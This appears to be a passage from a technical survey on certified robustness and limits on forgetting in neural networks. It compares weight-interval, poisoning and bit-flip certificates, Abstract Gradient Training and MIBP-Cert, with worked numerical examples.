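| Method | What may vary | Guarantee | Tightness | Cost | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight intervals | Weights, within a box | Certain, and fixed before later training | Loose; worsens quickly with depth | Three to four forward passes | Small networks; one trainable layer on a frozen language model |
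| Input intervals | Inputs, within a box | Certain, for fixed weights | Loose, unless training adapts the weights | About two forward passes | Seven-layer convolutional networks |
| Linear relaxations | Inputs; weights with extra rules | Certain | Usually tighter than intervals | A backward pass through the bounds for each layer | ResNet-34 |
| Branch and bound | Inputs | Certain | Exact if it finishes | Up to 1,000 seconds or more | Seven-layer convolutional networks |
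| Lipschitz bounds | Inputs, by total length of change | Certain | Depends on specially designed layers | One forward pass | About a billion parameters |
| Randomised smoothing | Inputs, by total length of change | Probabilistic, for a vote over noisy copies | Limited by the noise and sample size | 10,000 or more forward passes | ImageNet classifiers |
| SHIELD | Inputs, within a box | Certain only after rechecking the final network | As for input intervals | As for input intervals, plus the hypernetwork | ResNet-18 |

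## How does it compare with certificates against altered weights or training data?

Several other certificates bound the behavior of every network whose weights lie in a given set. They cover rounded weights, hardware attacks, networks with random weights and corrupted training data. They differ from a limit on forgetting mainly in what keeps the actual weights inside the set.

### Rounding, attacks and random weights

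In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) look for the largest $\varepsilon$ such that changing every weight in a layer by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot change the network's answer on a given input. They bound each logit by linear functions of the altered weights, then find $\varepsilon$ by bisection. When several layers change at once, their weights multiply one another, so the method combines the linear bounds with intervals.

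Certificates against altered weights can be used to study fault sneaking attacks, which slightly alter the weights of one layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images but still classifies most others correctly. The table compares the certified change with the change made by actual attacks on a ten-layer MNIST network.

| Layer altered | Certified change per weight | Largest change in the attack |
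|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The certified change shrinks by a factor of 12 to 28 with each step back from the output. Most of this drop probably comes from bounds that loosen with depth, since attacks on layer 7 needed changes only 1.7 times smaller than those on layer 10. Weng and colleagues mention the loosening bounds, but also interpret the drop as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable.

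The same radius can guide quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits by moving it to the nearest permitted value. Keeping the rounded weights within a certified radius of the originals improved the test accuracy of an eight-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, by about 10%. This limit does not guarantee the accuracy, because it was the median radius over 100 training images, and half of those images have a smaller radius.

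In *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a guaranteed accuracy that covers a continuous family of quantisation methods. They raise this accuracy by training with interval bounds, and report non-trivial guarantees for several architectures on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Rounding can also invalidate a guaranteed limit on forgetting. If a weight must stay in $[0.42,0.48]$ and the hardware can store only multiples of 0.1, every value it can store lies outside the interval. A developer who quantises a network after continual learning therefore has to check that the rounded weights are still within their intervals.

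Hardware attacks that flip single bits need a different kind of set of allowed weights. Flipping the top bit of an eight-bit weight moves it by 128 steps, so a box that allowed this for every weight would certify almost nothing. But an attacker who can flip only one bit changes only one weight, so a verifier can consider the weights one at a time. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) derives sound linear bounds for the product of an uncertain weight and a ReLU's output.

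A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a network drawn from this distribution gives a safe output for every input in some region. Their algorithm draws sample networks and puts a weight box around each. It then passes intervals for the inputs and the weights through the network together, and keeps the boxes that pass the safety test. If the weights are independent and the boxes do not overlap, then

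$$P_{\text{safe}}\ \ge\ \sum_i\prod_j \Pr\big(\underline w_j^{\,i}\le w_j\le\overline w_j^{\,i}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the boxes and $j$ over the weights.

The probability that a box contains all of a network's independent weights is the product of the probabilities for each weight, so large networks need wide intervals. For a box to contain 90% of the probability of a million independent normal weights, every interval must extend about 5.3 standard deviations to either side of the mean.

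On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the interval version certified probabilities of at least 97% for four safety properties, taking 26 to 136 seconds for each. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units. Linear bounds raised the lowest result from 97.0% to 98.7% but took about five times as long. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units had a certified probability above 90% for more than half of 100 test images. But this result covered pixel changes of only up to 0.001, compared with 0.3 in the certified-training results of the previous section. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) derives lower bounds that are provably tighter than those from sampling-based methods.

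None of these methods has to control the weights. A rounding rule determines the rounded weights, and a known distribution produces the Bayesian ones. An attacker can exceed the certified change, as every attack in the table did. In continual learning, the developer runs the later training and can clip the weights to the box after every step. Clipping turns a guarantee about the networks in the box into a limit on forgetting. It also makes the shape of the box important, because the next task's solution must lie inside it. Weng and colleagues had less reason to shape their set and used one radius for all the weights in a layer.

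### One update in Abstract Gradient Training

Abstract Gradient Training computes the boxes used in the generalization bounds discussed earlier. Each box contains all the weights that training could have reached with somewhat different data. Sosnin and colleagues described the method in full in November 2025, allowing for up to $n$ examples to be missing, replaced or slightly altered. The box starts as a single point because the initial weights are known, and it widens as training proceeds.

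Each update has four steps:

1. Intervals pass forward through the network and bound its outputs on every example in the batch.
2. Intervals pass backward and bound each example's gradient. Backpropagation multiplies matrices and the slopes of activation functions, so the usual product rules apply. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, or anywhere in $[0,1]$ if its input interval contains zero.
3. The algorithm bounds the average gradient $g$, allowing for the examples that might have been different.
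4. With learning rate $\alpha$, each weight's new interval is $[\underline\theta-\alpha\overline g,\ \overline\theta-\alpha\underline g]$.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0 and is trained with the loss $(w-y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The batch has four examples with targets 1, 2, 2 and 3, so their gradients, $2(w-y)$, are −2, −4, −4 and −6. If any one example might be missing, the average gradient is lowest without the first example, at −4.67, and highest without the last, at −3.33. The weight therefore lies in $[0.333,0.467]$ after the first update.

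The second update starts from this interval, so each gradient is an interval too. Their average lies between −4.0 and −2.4, and the new interval for the weight is $[0.573,0.867]$. Retraining without each example in turn gives values from 0.60 to 0.84, so the computed interval is sound but slightly too wide.

The excess is larger with many weights. The calculation leaves out whichever examples are worst for each weight separately, and it makes a new choice in every batch. In reality, the same examples would be missing for all the weights and throughout training.

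If an example could be replaced by anything, its gradient would have no limit. For this case, Sosnin and colleagues clip every element of each example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ during training. In every case, the certificate assumes the same initial weights, order of examples and training settings.

### Poisoned data, deleted data and privacy

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts some of the training examples. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on retinal scans. They first trained a network without one rare disease class, then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from that class. An attacker had to mislabel at least 600 of the 3,000 scans from that class in each batch before the certified accuracy fell to the level of the network before the update. Small changes to the images did more damage, since altering about 500 scans by slightly more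 than 0.02 per pixel was enough to cause the same drop.

On MNIST with flipped labels, the method took seconds but gave weaker guarantees than another method, which takes about 20 hours to train 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data. Interval bounds are especially loose for problems with many classes, and even this result required first compressing each image to 32 numbers.

The same boxes can help with requests to delete personal data. If every network in the box for $n$ removed examples gives the same answer to a query, retraining without any $n$ of the training examples would not change that answer. A company could then keep answering such queries without retraining until it had received $n$ deletion requests. Sosnin and colleagues propose this use but illustrate it only on an artificial dataset with two input features. Unlike BARRIER, which erases a concept from the network,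 the certificate removes nothing and shows only that particular answers do not depend on the deleted examples.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a model's answers so that they reveal little about any one person's data. The amount of noise depends on the answer's sensitivity, which is how much one person's data could change it. For a classifier with two classes, this is at most 1. If replacing up to $n$ examples cannot change a prediction, a data-dependent measure of sensitivity is at most $e^{-\beta n}$, where $\beta$ can be about a sixth of the privacy budget $\epsilon$ (a smaller budget means stricter privacy). With $\epsilon=2$ and $n=15$, this measure is at most 0.007. The noise then has a scale of about 0.02 instead of 0.5, but its distribution has heavier tails.

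In tests on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, this approach kept accuracy close to the noise-free level at budgets up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. The film-review classifier took GPT-2 embeddings as input, much like the classifiers on frozen language models that have given the clearest limits on forgetting.

### Deriving the box or choosing it

A limit on forgetting starts from a box of weights and allows any training process that stays inside it. Abstract Gradient Training instead starts from a known training process, including the dataset, learning rate and number of updates, and computes which weights that process could reach.

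The two approaches overlap when every example in every batch could be replaced and the gradients are clipped. The average gradient can then lie anywhere between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so after $T$ updates a weight can be up to $\alpha\kappa T$ from its starting value. With a learning rate of $\alpha=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.1$, a weight with a radius of 0.01 could not leave its interval in the first ten updates, whatever the data. Clipping the weights themselves is more useful because it allows any number of updates.

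A weight box protects only the old tasks, so a network trained on poisoned data for a new task may learn nothing useful about that task. Abstract Gradient Training can guarantee some accuracy on the new task if the attacker changes only a limited number of examples.

### Why the boxes keep growing

Intervals that pass through training can never shrink, even when ordinary training is converging, a weakness that weight boxes for continual learning avoid. In step 4, the width of the new interval is the old width plus $\alpha$ times the width of the gradient interval, and neither term can be negative. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025), in *MIBP-Cert*, credit this finding to their earlier method FullCert and report that the growth can make certified training diverge.

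The one-weight example behaves this way. After $t$ updates, the computed interval has width $\tfrac23(1.2^t-1)$, which is 3.5 after ten updates and 25 after twenty. The true range is never wider than 0.67. The cause is the dependency problem, because the update

$$w-0.2\,(w-\bar y)$$

contains $w$ twice, where $\bar y$ is the average target. Rewriting it as $0.8w+0.2\bar y$ removes the repetition, and the intervals then match the true range at every step.

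*MIBP-Cert* passes the whole update to an optimisation solver, because nobody can simplify a neural network's update by hand like this. The forward pass, loss, backward pass and weight change become constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs. The solver then finds the lowest and highest value each new weight can take. This preserves the relations between quantities within an update, so the intervals can shrink.

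The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles. The columns show how far an attacker may move each coordinate of the training points. The times are for one epoch of training a network with about 100 weights.

| Method | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 83.9 | 82.2 | 71.5 | 0.01 s |
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 0.04 s |
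| MIBP-Cert | 83.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 19 s or more |

The tighter bounds make no difference for small changes but add about ten points for the largest. They also allow more realistic kinds of error. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues let every missing answer about mental health take any valid value. For 98.6% of the test cases, no choice of those values in the training data could change the prediction.

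Training time rises quickly with the number of weights. One epoch took 0.75 seconds with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds with 152. Each update requires solving two optimisation problems per weight, so InterContiNet's FashionMNIST network would require solving about 950,000 per update.

The method also discards the relations between weights after each update, which may cause much of the remaining looseness. Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect on a model with ten weights, trained for 14 updates with one label possibly flipped. The ten intervals had a total width of 340 with interval arithmetic and 199 when a solver handled each update exactly but separately. When the solver handled all 14 updates together, the total width was 15, but the calculation took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

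A limit on forgetting doesn't have this problem, because its intervals pass through the network but not through the training. A weight box could also help Abstract Gradient Training. If training clips each weight to a box, the algorithm can clip both ends of the computed interval in the same way, so the interval cannot become wider than the box.

### Ranges for neurons instead of weights

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, also keep a guarantee through retraining, but they store intervals for the neurons' values. "Regression" here seems to have its software meaning, an update that breaks something that previously worked, since the networks they describe are classifiers. One advises aircraft, and one of its verified properties is that in certain situations it never reports that there is no conflict.

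The certificate for a property lists a range for every neuron. Whenever a layer's inputs lie within their ranges, its outputs must lie within theirs, and the final layer's ranges must imply the property. An independent checker can therefore test each layer separately.

Retraining uses the certificates in three ways. It adds a few artificial examples, drawn from the inputs each property covers and labelled by the old network. A penalty discourages weight changes that would break a certificate. After each epoch, a clipping step repairs any broken certificate by relaxing some of its ranges or adjusting the weights.

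Bounding the output allows more freedom than confining the weights to a box. In the earlier model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the old task allowed outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 on the input $(1,-1)$. This output range permits all weights in a diagonal strip, including $(0.9,0.9)$, which solved both tasks but lay outside the box.

Pham and Sun report that their method preserved all the verified properties on four datasets, while ordinary continual learning often broke some. They describe the aim as preserving the properties "as long as possible", which is weaker than a limit fixed before retraining. Adding classes can also change a prediction without violating a certificate. For example, if a network that classifies 0 and 1 gains outputs for 2 and 3, a certificate that the logit for 1 exceeds the logit for 0 does not prevent a new logit from exceeding both.

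Storage is the main obstacle to using this for a whole task. The digit example certifies 25 images, each with its own ranges. For the 12,000 training images of a split-MNIST task and a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, the ranges would take about 19 million numbers, 20 times as many as a weight box. Each certificate also includes the range of inputs it covers, so it effectively stores the old image.
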